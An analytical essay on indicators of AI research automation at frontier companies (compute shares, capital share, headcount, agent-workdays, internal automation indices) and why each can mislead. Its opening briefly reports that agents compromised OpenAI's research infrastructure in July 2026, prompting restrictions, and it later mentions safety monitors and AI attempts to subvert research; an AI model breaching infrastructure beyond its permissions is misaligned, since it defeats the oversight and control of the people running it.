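The share of chips devoted to one kind of work can change drastically within a week. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the isolated software environments used in training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused it for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

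On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra models, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have cyber capabilities in the most dangerous category of the company's safety policy. Work on Astra could now take place only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

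The 17.2% rise for other models could offset 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models only if the other models started with about 2.9 times as many chips. Out of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models therefore had about 25 before the restrictions and 10 afterwards, while other models went from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving training and experiments to models they could still use, which fits what its staff reported. That is plausible, since the company had the chips whether it used them or not, and a researcher who can't run one experiment usually has another to run. But the evidence covers only reinforcement learning during one week at one company. Teams were also still recovering from the July shutdown, so some of the increase for other models might have happened without the August restrictions.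 The earlier use of Astra was also unusual, because between 20 July and 6 August more than half of the chips allocated to Astra experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures.

A security rule cut the Astra class's share of compute from about a quarter to about a tenth. If Anthropic had faced a similar disruption during its week in July, its figure of 12% could have been far from typical.

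Restrictions could also produce a false sign of automation. If agents use 12 of every 100 units of research compute and a new rule leaves 20 units of training capacity idle, the agents' share of the compute in use rises to 15%, even though their work hasn't changed. Publishing absolute amounts alongside shares would prevent this mistake. But absolute amounts could also mislead if researchers fill the idle chips with agents doing work that nobody would otherwise have considered worth the compute. Internal inference would then rise, but much of it would add little to research.

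A deliberate slowdown would cause similar shifts on a larger scale. Anthropic says it expects its own figures to change if companies coordinate to slow frontier AI development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. If they agreed to do less training, the share of compute used for internal inference could rise while progress slowed.

### A common log

Dean and Larsen propose a standard way of recording compute that would solve several of these classification problems. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours and converted to a common unit. Each entry would fall under research, external inference, internal inference or monitoring, and would record which chips the job used, when it ran and who was responsible. People and AI systems would then classify the work. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent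 auditor would check it.

Two of the fields are especially useful for detecting automation. One links each research job to the agent that started it, if there was one. The company in the earlier example could then report that its agents used 10 units and launched experiments that used another 45, rather than giving a single figure that could mean either. The other field records whether a model's output is used in training, which would separate agents that write training data from those that work on code.

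The published summary would be less useful than the log. Dean and Larsen designed the summary to verify agreements to slow AI development, so it mainly separates work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. In their made-up example, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer use that feeds into training, and 4% to checking for misuse, while 7% is idle. The 64% combines coding agents with large training runs, so a company would have to publish a further breakdown before anyone could use the disclosure to track automation.

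Dean and Larsen estimate that auditing beyond the basic log could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to misreport. That may be accurate enough to tell whether a company has cut its capabilities research by half, but too coarse to measure internal inference. In the made-up disclosure, internal inference's 12% of research compute would be about 8% of all compute, so an error of six percentage points of the total would be nearly as large as the share being measured. The error would matter less for a trend if it stayed the same between disclosures.

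Even with better auditing, the links between agents and jobs would show which agent started an experiment, but not who decided to run it. A researcher might make that decision and have an agent start the experiment with a one-line instruction. In another team, an agent might propose the experiment, design it and write the code, and a person might only approve the launch. The first experiment would be logged under AI and the second under a human, although AI did more of the work in the second.

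## Compute's share of research spending

Computing records can show how much agents are used, but they leave out the people who might have done the work instead. Capital share covers both, because it compares what a company spends on computing for research with everything it spends on research. Chan and colleagues define it as

capital share = (compute costs for research / total research spending) × 100

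Total research spending includes pay, compute and other costs. A company that spends $10 billion on research, $7 billion of it on compute, has a capital share of 70%.

Automation should raise compute's share of research spending, because giving work to agents increases spending on compute and may reduce spending on pay. Research spending also includes, under "other costs", fees to outside firms that write and check training examples, whose workers the company's headcount doesn't include. If agents replace these firms, this share rises even if the company employs as many people as before.

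Chan and colleagues rate the measure as highly feasible, since separating compute from pay is ordinary accounting and tax law's standard definitions of research could help make companies' figures comparable. They consider the figure only moderately sensitive because it reveals the basic structure of a company's spending but none of its techniques. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish an industry-wide total.

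### Two other kinds of capital share

Economists usually use "capital share" to mean the part of a country's income that goes to the owners of capital, as profit, interest or rent, rather than to workers. It can easily diverge from compute's share of research spending. If an AI company rents $1 billion of chips, the whole amount counts as compute in its research budget. In the national accounts, the part of that $1 billion that pays the engineers who designed the chips counts as labour income.

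Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, proposed a broader measure, the *network-adjusted capital share*, in *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?* (2026). Chan and colleagues describe it as a measure of how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

In a simplified example of the adjustment, a lab spends $100 on research, paying $15 to its researchers and $85 to a cloud company for compute, so its ordinary capital share is 85%. The cloud company pays $10 of that $85 to its staff and $60 to a chip maker, and keeps $15 as the return on its buildings and equipment. The chip maker pays $20 to its staff and keeps $40 as the return on its factories. Staff at all three receive $45 of the original $100, so the adjusted capital share is 55%. A full calculation would also include the companies that build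 the chip maker's machines and supply its electricity.

Suppose agents then replace all the researchers and the lab spends the whole $100 on compute. Its ordinary capital share rises to 100%, but its adjusted share is only about 65%, because about 35 cents of every dollar spent on compute still goes to people. The lab has fully automated its research but still depends on the work of the chip maker's staff.

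Forethought, a research group that interviewed Trammell, describes the underlying question as whether capital is becoming "truly self-replicating", which matters a great deal for long-run economic growth. The adjusted share is less useful for tracking AI research, because robots in a chip factory would raise it even if AI researchers worked exactly as before.

### A tenfold rise that barely shows

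Capital share's main weakness is that most research compute is not used for agents. A hypothetical company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research staff and $8.5 billion on research compute, including $0.2 billion to run research agents, has a capital share of 85%. If its spending on agents grows tenfold, to $2 billion, and nothing else changes, compute rises to $10.3 billion out of $11.8 billion, and capital share rises only to about 87%.

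Agents' share of the company's combined spending on agents and staff has risen from about 12% to 57%. An outsider would probably still dismiss the two-percentage-point change in compute's share of research spending as noise.

Capital share hardly moves because agents started at 2% of the budget and the share was already 85%, which left it little room to rise. The same growth in spending on agents would raise capital share much more in a company that spent most of its research budget on pay.

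Other compute spending can easily outweigh the effect of agents. If the company doubled all its compute other than agents, say to train a much larger model, its capital share would rise to 92%, an increase about three times as large as the one agents caused. A failed training run that cost an extra $1.8 billion would raise capital share by as much as the tenfold growth in agents, because the formula includes all compute spending, whether or not it produced anything.

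Chan and colleagues note that compute's share could rise for reasons other than automation, including larger training runs and wasteful use. They suggest also looking at how compute is divided, which could help distinguish more spending on inference from more spending on training. With both sets of figures, an analyst could exclude spending on training runs and directly compare spending on agents with spending on staff.

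### Comparing agents with staff

This narrower ratio is spending on agents' inference divided by the sum of that spending and research pay. The table shows it alongside capital share for the hypothetical company.

| Change to the original budget | Capital share | Agents' share of agents plus staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 12% |
| Spending on agents grows tenfold | 87% | 57% |
| The same, and half the staff leave | 93% | 73% |
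| The same growth in agents, and pay doubles | 77% | 40% |
| All compute except agents doubles | 92% | 12% |

The narrower ratio is the better indicator because it rises sharply with spending on agents and is unaffected by training runs. In the fourth row, the company spends ten times as much on agents, but capital share falls below its starting value because pay has doubled. The narrower ratio still more than triples.

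The ratio of spending on agents' reasoning to spending on staff leaves out the experiments that agents launch, which may cost far more than the reasoning itself. The ratio also rises when agents do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as the thousand training environments that one employee generated. A company could therefore spend more on agents than on staff even if agents had taken over little of the work people did.

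Better chips and software can lower the ratio even as automation advances. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A given amount of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work. If the hypothetical company's agents did the same work as before and its costs fell in proportion, their $2 billion bill would shrink to about $1.1 billion, and their share would drop from 57% to 43%. In practice, researchers would probably use agents more if they were cheaper.

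Pricing agents' work is a bigger difficulty. A company can value the work at list price, which is what outside customers would pay, or at the cost of the computing. If the $2 billion is a list price and the computing costs half that, agents' share is 40% instead of 57%. If the computing costs a quarter of the list price, their share is 25%.

The right price for agents depends on what else the company could do with its chips. If it turns customers away to keep agents running, the agents cost it the list price those customers would have paid. Agents run overnight on idle chips cost little more than the electricity. But capital share uses actual compute costs, so an analyst who values agents at list price and the rest of the budget at cost will overstate capital share.

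### When chips or researchers become more expensive

Both measures use spending, and spending changes with prices. The CES function from the discussion of cheaper research labour shows how much this matters. It makes the ratio of compute spending to labour spending proportional to

[r / (w/a)]^(1−σ)

where *r* is the price of compute, *w* the wage, *a* researcher uplift and σ the elasticity of substitution. Starting from a capital share of 70%, the ratio is 70/30, or 2.33. If the elasticity is 0.5 and compute doubles in price, the ratio grows by the square root of 2 to 3.30, and capital share rises to about 77%. Nobody has automated anything. If pay doubles instead, the ratio falls to 1.65 and capital share to about 62%.

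| Change | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Compute doubles in price | 77% | 70% | 54% |
| Pay doubles | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| AI doubles what each researcher gets done, at no cost | 77% | 70% | 54% |

The second and last rows are identical at every elasticity. Only the price of compute relative to a unit of research labour matters, so doubling the price of compute changes the budget in the same way as AI that makes researchers twice as productive. Readers of the accounts therefore cannot distinguish the two, however precise the accounts are.

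The number of chips a company buys can help distinguish a rise in the price of compute from a rise in researchers' productivity due to AI. Suppose the company's total budget is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 0.5. If the price of compute doubles, the company cuts its research staff by about 22% and buys 45% fewer chips. If AI doubles each researcher's output, the company cuts staff by the same amount but buys 10% more chips. Publishing chip-hours alongside capital share would therefore remove much of the ambiguity.

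Higher pay for researchers could fully offset automation's effect on capital share. If AI makes each researcher twice as productive, rival companies have good reason to bid more for researchers, and if pay doubles as a result, capital share returns to 70%. When the elasticity is 0.5, halving the price of compute also cancels the effect of doubling researcher uplift. A flat capital share is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed.

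The direction of all these effects depends on the elasticity, which may change with automation. Forethought's summary of the Trammell interview refers to full automation turning capital and labour into "gross substitutes", meaning an elasticity above 1. If research followed the same path, more expensive compute would raise capital share early on and lower it later.

Companies also can't adjust immediately. If contracts fix the number of chips and the company keeps its staff, a doubling of the price of compute raises capital share from 70% to 82%. The share would then fall towards 77% as the company adapted, which might look as though automation had reversed.

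Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost considerably more than similar computing under multi-year contracts. If it cost twice as much, the total would have been $7.4 billion at multi-year prices, so Anthropic paid about a third more than it would have at those prices. A price rise of that size would raise compute's share at the 70% company to 73% at an elasticity of 0.5, or to 76% if the company couldn't adjust. Either increase is larger than the one from a tenfold rise in spending on agents in the earlier example.

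### Shares, owned chips and other accounting choices

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, whose value can change much faster than the researchers' work. Suppose the $1.5 billion that the hypothetical company spends on research staff consists of $0.6 billion in cash and $0.9 billion in shares. Excluding the shares because they are not a cash expense raises capital share from 85% to 93%. If the shares are counted and the company's value triples, granting the same number of new shares raises staff costs to $3.3 billion and lowers capital share from 85% to 72%, even though the company has the same staff and chips.

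The timing of these costs can also be misleading. Some private companies grant shares on condition that the company later lists on the stock market. When it lists, it records several years of awards as an expense in a single quarter, so labour costs jump. If Anthropic's awards worked this way, its first accounts as a listed company would understate its capital share.

The capital share also depends on how much of employees' pay counts as research. In an analysis of whether AI companies can become profitable, Epoch AI assumed, as its best guess, that 40% of stock compensation went towards running models and the rest towards research and development, because about 40% of compute went to inference. If a company has $2.5 billion of staff costs and spends $8.5 billion on research compute, assigning 40% of pay to running models gives a capital share of 85%. Assigning 20% gives 81%, and assigning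 60% gives 89%.

Capital share is also harder to measure when a company owns its chips. A company that rents computing records the cost as it uses it, while one that buys $4 billion of chips might record $1 billion a year for four years. If an analyst instead counts the whole purchase in the first year, capital share jumps and then falls, even though the chips do the same work in all four years. Companies that own chips are therefore hard to compare with those that rent unless the analyst adjusts the accounts.

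### What the accounts show

The historical baseline comes from Cottier and others (2024), who estimated that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the rest, capital's share was about two thirds. Their estimate covers the development of particular models, not a company's whole research programme, and dates from before agents did much research.

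Capital share was probably rising fast even then. At the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI after November 2022, compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, so compute spending per employee grew by about 60% a year. If pay per employee had stayed constant, capital share would have risen from two thirds to 76% after one year and 84% after two. Pay per employee would also have had to grow by about 60% a year to keep capital share steady. A further rise in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of automation unless it is clearly faster than this earlier trend.

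Spending on compute has continued to climb. You finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's growth at four times a year, compared with three times at OpenAI. TrueUp's figures imply that Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold in the year to the second half of 2026, so compute spending per employee grew by roughly half. This is no faster than at OpenAI in the earlier period, although both comparisons include staff outside research and compute used to serve customers.

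OpenAI's capital share will probably rise in 2026 regardless of how much research its agents automate. Epoch AI notes that Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that OpenAI would triple its compute spending. The ratio of compute spending to staff pay would stay the same only if staff pay also tripled.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing provide the best recent figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports unaudited third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, so operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up roughly 56% of those costs.

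The net loss is a much worse guide to spending. Fortune attributes most of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but Anthropic's entire compute bill was less than half that amount. Adding the net loss to revenue would put the company's costs at about $40 billion, more than twice the real figure.

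Published figures don't separate Anthropic's research from its service to customers, or its researchers' pay from other expenses. The company had about 4,300 employees, estimated from its revenue per employee. Counting all of them as researchers overstates research spending other than compute, but leaving out data and other research costs understates it. The table shows roughly how much this matters at two levels of pay: $1 million a year, as in the thirty-researcher company, and $3 million, close to the average at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

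| Research's part of Anthropic's $9.9 billion | Capital share at $1 million per employee | Capital share at $3 million per employee |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 51% |
| Half | 82% | 61% |
| Two thirds | 86% | 67% |

Assumptions that an outsider could reasonably make give results from 51% to 86%, so the public figures are far too imprecise to detect a change of two percentage points.

Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in more detail. It separates research compute from other compute and counts non-cash costs such as shares. It shows staff costs for the two Chinese companies but can't isolate them for Anthropic. Its Anthropic data rely on reporting by The Information, including "optimistic" company projections of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025. Those projections imply costs of about $9.7 billion. The loss excludes depreciation, the yearly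 cost of owned equipment, so the same calculation would miss much of the compute cost of a company that owned its chips.

The breakdown for MiniMax and Z.ai still combines researchers' pay with that of other staff, but it can give a lower limit on compute's share of research spending. Dividing research compute by research compute plus all staff costs gives a smaller share than counting only researchers' pay would, as long as other research costs are minor.

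It is easier to find out how much an AI company will spend than what the spending will be for. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments outside that total. Rubio-Licht reports that infrastructure accounts for a large majority of the commitments and that about $448 billion is due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, compared with a current rate of about $40 billion for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's capital share in 2029 will therefore depend partly on contracts it had signed by 2026, even if its agents are much less useful than it hoped.

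### OpenAI's agents and its pay bill

OpenAI's November 2026 account of research acceleration makes the narrower comparison, between internal agent usage and human labour costs. It classes this comparison as a measure of research inputs, along with agent usage and how researchers spend their time, and classes code, experiments and model capability as outputs. This is sensible because spending on agents reflects the effort put into research but doesn't measure what the research produced.

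OpenAI's figures for individual researchers, which value agent use at list price, can be used to calculate a minimum for average use per researcher. In October, the top tenth of researchers each had agent use worth at least $23,000 a day, and the next 40% each had at least the median of $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be at least $3,260 a day. The table applies this method to all three months for which the company has given figures, assuming 250 working days a year and $1 million of pay per researcher.

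| 2026 | Minimum average use per day | Minimum use per year | Agents' share of agents plus pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | $940 | $235,000 | at least 19% |
| September | $1,710 | $430,000 | at least 30% |
| October | $3,260 | $815,000 | at least 45% |

The minimum share depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agents cost OpenAI half the list price, the minimum for October falls from 45% to 29%. If researchers also cost $3 million each, it falls to 12%. But under any of these assumptions, the minimum value of agent use relative to pay rose about three and a half times between mid-August and October, as long as pay and the ratio of cost to list price stayed constant. Some of this increase could come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

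Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked (OpenAI, 2026). By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of all working hours in research, but possibly for as little as 19% of the combined cost of agents and researchers. At the August minimum, an agent-workday cost about $300 at list price, compared with $4,000 per workday for a researcher on $1 million a year.

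Neither percentage measures how much of the research agents did. An agent that spends eight hours retrying a broken job adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours finding the bug, and it may cost more. Still, the gap between hours and dollars suggests that a cheap agent can take over a lot of routine work before it makes much difference to a budget.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what fraction of research spending goes to people, data, experiment compute and inference for research. They count this among the biggest gaps in public knowledge about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Readers could calculate both capital share and the narrower ratio from these four percentages if companies also stated how they priced inference and shares. The percentages wouldn't reveal a company's total spending.

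## Whether the indicators agree with companies' own measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic handed much more of their research to AI during 2026, according to their own measurements. If the indirect indicators (headcount, the spread of performance, the division of compute and capital share) reveal automation, they should have changed over the same months, and changed less at a company that automated less.

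The test is only as reliable as the companies' direct measures of AI's part in the work. The companies developed these measures quickly and without a common method, and AI models did much of the measuring.

### Research led by Claude

Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's automation scale, on which 5 is the highest level. IT之家 reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4, at which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level request and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and Claude, and none of it reached level 5.

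Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them under 542 headings, of which 378 are the most detailed. Claude then researched how staff do these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

A rater that overstates AI's role could produce a figure of 26% when the true figure is lower. Suppose Claude led 20% of the work, people and Claude collaborated on another 70%, and the rater wrongly put a tenth of the collaborative work at level 4. The index would then read 27%. But February's result limits the size of this error. If half of the work was already collaborative then, the same rater would have put at least 5% at level 4, and the actual figure was less than 1%. Overrating alone can't explain the rise unless Anthropic changed the rater or its record-keeping between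 the two measurements.

The reliance on documents is a more serious problem. Agents leave logs of everything they do, while two researchers who drop a project over lunch may leave no record. A sample of written records will therefore tend to contain too much of the agents' work and too little human judgement.

The index also can't show how much work AI took over from people. Suppose staff did 100 tasks a week in February and still do all of them in August, while Claude leads 35 extra tasks a week that nobody would have done before. Claude then leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over any of the staff's work.

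Moving a task from level 3 to level 4 can also be a small change. If every task that Claude led in August had been at level 3 in February, the average level of all the work would have risen by only about a quarter of a level. Level 4 also doesn't imply close supervision. Anthropic's safety monitors, which are separate from the supervision of individual tasks, flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

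Still, 26% fits what Anthropic said at the time about the speed of its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but probably not twice as fast. If the index measured shares of working time and Claude did its 26% instantly, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35. Research would be twice as fast only if AI also made the other 74% about one and a half times as fast.

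### Agent-workdays and finished tasks at OpenAI

In mid-August, OpenAI had 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, including the time of subagents that other agents start. OpenAI says its figures cover most, but not all, agent use.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, not a day's worth of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, which several agents can accumulate at once. One agent per researcher, left on day and night, would log 24 hours, almost the whole figure. Much of that time could be spent waiting for a training run.

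Running time can also understate what agents do. An agent that needs ten minutes for a job that would take a person all day adds only 0.02 agent-workdays. If OpenAI made its models twice as fast and gave them the same work, the number of agent-workdays would fall by half. The rise since June is good evidence that researchers delegated more, but we can't use it to estimate how much research the agents finished.

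Task success comes closer to that. In November OpenAI reported that agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded, and the company leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain.

Those omissions could skew the success rate. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 60 out of 100 tasks and finds that agents completed 46% of them, or about 28. The true success rate could be anywhere from 28%, if the other 40 tasks all failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. The trend in OpenAI's figure is more reliable than its level, provided the tasks with unknown outcomes stay similar from month to month.

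The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they learn which tasks agents handle well and do the rest themselves, the rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. If they hand over harder tasks as their trust grows, the rate understates the agents' improvement. OpenAI says researchers are increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which makes understatement likely, although sorting tasks by length removes some of it.

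Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time that delegation saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a success rate of 23%, delegating saves about 11 minutes on average. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes, more than four times as much. This may partly explain why agent use grew so much faster than success rates.

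### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind gave a more sober account in October. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab found no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of the new model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment.

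The other 12% of Google's code changes apparently needed no human involvement, whereas no measured work at Anthropic reached level 5. This difference is probably mainly because the two companies measured different units of work. A code change can be as small as updating the version number of a software library, which a program can do unattended long before it can run an experiment.

Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which requires much less of the AI than building them alone.

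The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. AI could be a major factor even if progress is steady, since progress might otherwise have slowed, for example because good ideas had become harder to find. Release dates can also move closer together without capability rising any faster. The lab's work may also have changed a lot in those six weeks, or people may speak more generously in an interview about new products than they write in a technical report. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, because Google DeepMind has published one measurement of its code changes and no trend.

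### The indicators over the same months

The table lists these direct measures beside the indirect indicators. The last column shows whether each indicator moved in the direction automation should push it.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What is public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct measures* | | | | |
| Research led by Claude, Anthropic | under 1%, February | 26%, August | Two readings | |
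| Agent-workdays per human workday, OpenAI | under 1, before June | 3.1, mid-August | Two readings | |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided, OpenAI | 23%, March | 46%, November report | Series | |
| Code changes that needed a person, Google DeepMind | | about 88%, October | One snapshot | |
| *Indirect indicators* | | | | |
| Headcount, Anthropic | about 1,500, second half of 2025 | 4,000, second half of 2026 | Total staff; nothing on researchers alone | Failed |
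| Spread of performance, any company | | | Nothing, except on agent use | Untested |
| Coding agents' share of research compute, OpenAI | starting level unknown | 100 times the starting level, July | Growth over six months, but no level | Passed |
| AI-driven share of research compute, Anthropic | | 12%, one week in July | One snapshot | Untested |
| Capital share, Anthropic | | 51% to 86%, third quarter | Nothing on research alone; rough outside estimate | Untested |
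| Agents' share of agents plus pay, OpenAI | at least 19%, mid-August | at least 45%, October | Series of three estimated minimums | Passed |
| All four indicators, Google DeepMind | | | Nothing on research alone | Untested |

Someone who relied on *headcount* would have concluded that Anthropic was automating none of its research. The company's total staff grew 2.7-fold in roughly the year when Claude went from leading almost none of that research to leading a quarter of it. The number of researchers could in principle have fallen while sales and operations grew rapidly, but Anthropic had plenty of money to hire both researchers and other staff.

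The *division of compute* agreed with OpenAI's own measurements, but this was an easy test. Coding agents' share of research compute and the number of agent-workdays both go up when a researcher starts another agent, so their agreement is little evidence that either tracks finished research. The changes also differed in size, with the compute share growing a hundredfold in about the period when the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

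The same objection applies to agents' share of the combined cost of agents and researchers, since the increase comes entirely from agent use. Nearly everything at these companies also grew in 2026, so any indicator that automation should raise had a good chance of passing.

A useful indicator should also change little when there is little automation. Capital share probably fails this test, because OpenAI's compute spending per employee was already growing by about 60% a year before agents did much research. Research's share of OpenAI's hiring had also fallen sharply by 2024, too early for agents to be the cause. By contrast, coding agents' share of compute was at most 1% before its hundredfold rise, so it would not have raised a false alarm in those years.

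Nobody can test the *spread of performance*, because no company publishes how much its individual researchers achieve. OpenAI's ratio of heavy to median agent use fell and then partly recovered between August and October, which doesn't fit a gap that is steadily widening or narrowing.

Comparing companies would be a harder test than following one company over time. If Google DeepMind has automated less than Anthropic, its agents should use a smaller share of research compute. Both labs have been growing, so growth alone would be less likely to produce that difference. But Google would have to publish the share, using the same definition as Anthropic.

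### One piece of work, four different results

The companies' direct measures can give different results for the same work. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to write a filter for training data. The agent and two subagents each run for six hours. The engineer corrects a misunderstanding halfway through, reads the finished code and merges it.

This job adds 18 hours, or 2.25 agent-workdays, to OpenAI's count of running time. It doesn't count as unaided in OpenAI's task-success figures, because the engineer stepped in. Google would include it among the 88% of code changes that needed a person. Anthropic's rater might put it at level 4, since Claude did most of the work from a high-level request, or at level 3 because of the correction. The job therefore looks heavily automated by one measure and not automated by another, even though no one misreported anything.

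This makes rankings of companies close to meaningless for now. Anthropic's 26% doesn't show that it is behind OpenAI, at 46%, or ahead of Google, at 12%. Each company's trend is more informative if its method stays the same, but all of them describe their methods as new and have good reasons to keep improving them.

Rival companies may begin to publish comparable series. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offering to work on shared measures. Pachocki had proposed that each company commit not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models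 well enough. However, loss tracks the quality of the models that research produces, regardless of whether people or AI did it. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful as agents.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that companies have supplied most of what the public knows about AI and its risks. The companies also choose which figures to release. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research lean towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from those reports.

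Companies have a reason to overstate automation to investors and customers. Anthropic published its index in September, two months before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay for businesses, to illustrate how better models make more work worth doing. Readers could easily take this to mean that each researcher now does four days' work in one. High figures may also attract recruits who want to work with the best tools.

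Besides fear of regulation, companies have other reasons to understate how much of their research is automated. Chan and colleagues add that results in which AI outperforms teams of humans and AI could stir public fears about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. They also expect that individual researchers might play down AI's role in important decisions to protect their reputations. A company with an unusually productive way of using agents also has a reason to withhold details, since competitors could use them to copy it.

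Companies that want regulation have a reason to show governments high figures, because evidence of rapid automation makes a slowdown seem more urgent. It also makes the company's technology seem more valuable. Fortune covered OpenAI's September figures together with Pachocki's warning about the dangers and call for a slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive called for one in the same month. These incentives don't make the figures false, but they mean an outsider can't infer the direction of any bias from whether the figures were meant for investors or governments.

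### What outsiders can check for themselves

Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers start with the division of compute and headcount. Checking LinkedIn profiles or the power supply of data centres would show whether a company had grossly exaggerated its headcount or total compute, but not whether Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research or 10%.

Anyone can also track how quickly models improve. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index of many benchmarks sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40% that October. Neither change is good evidence of automation. Both came well before agents did much research inside companies, and Epoch AI notes that the timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

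METR lists two other problems with using progress in this way. It is a lagging measure, because a capability shows up only once a company has built a model that has it. Attributing part of the progress to AI also requires estimating how much human researchers and additional training compute contributed, and only the company has good data on those.

Ordinary benchmarks help even less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that they can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. The argument is correct, although it is convenient for Anthropic, which controls such evidence.

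### Confidential reports and industry totals

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report capital share to governments confidentially. These reports would also cover how companies divide their compute, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and AI's attempts to subvert research. Companies could then give precise figures without showing them to competitors. A regulator could also require every company to use the same definitions, which no company can achieve alone. The reports would still need checking, because a company that fears regulation has as much reason to understate its automation to a government as to the public.

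Governments could publish the results as industry-wide totals or averages. But there are so few frontier companies that these figures might conceal less about each company's data than they seem to. If three companies of equal size have an average capital share of 80%, one whose share is 70% can work out that its two rivals average 85%.

Averages can also hide rapid automation at a single company, which is the development that matters most. If AI leads 10% of the research at each of five companies of equal size, and one of them then reaches 60%, the average rises only to 20%. The public would see a moderate increase while one company approached full automation. Publishing only the average does less harm if someone with the authority to act, such as a government, receives each company's report.

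### Evaluators inside companies

Outside experts could check the figures at their source. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With little effort, these evaluators could test the index's weakest step by asking a sample of researchers how they did particular tasks and comparing the answers with Claude's ratings.

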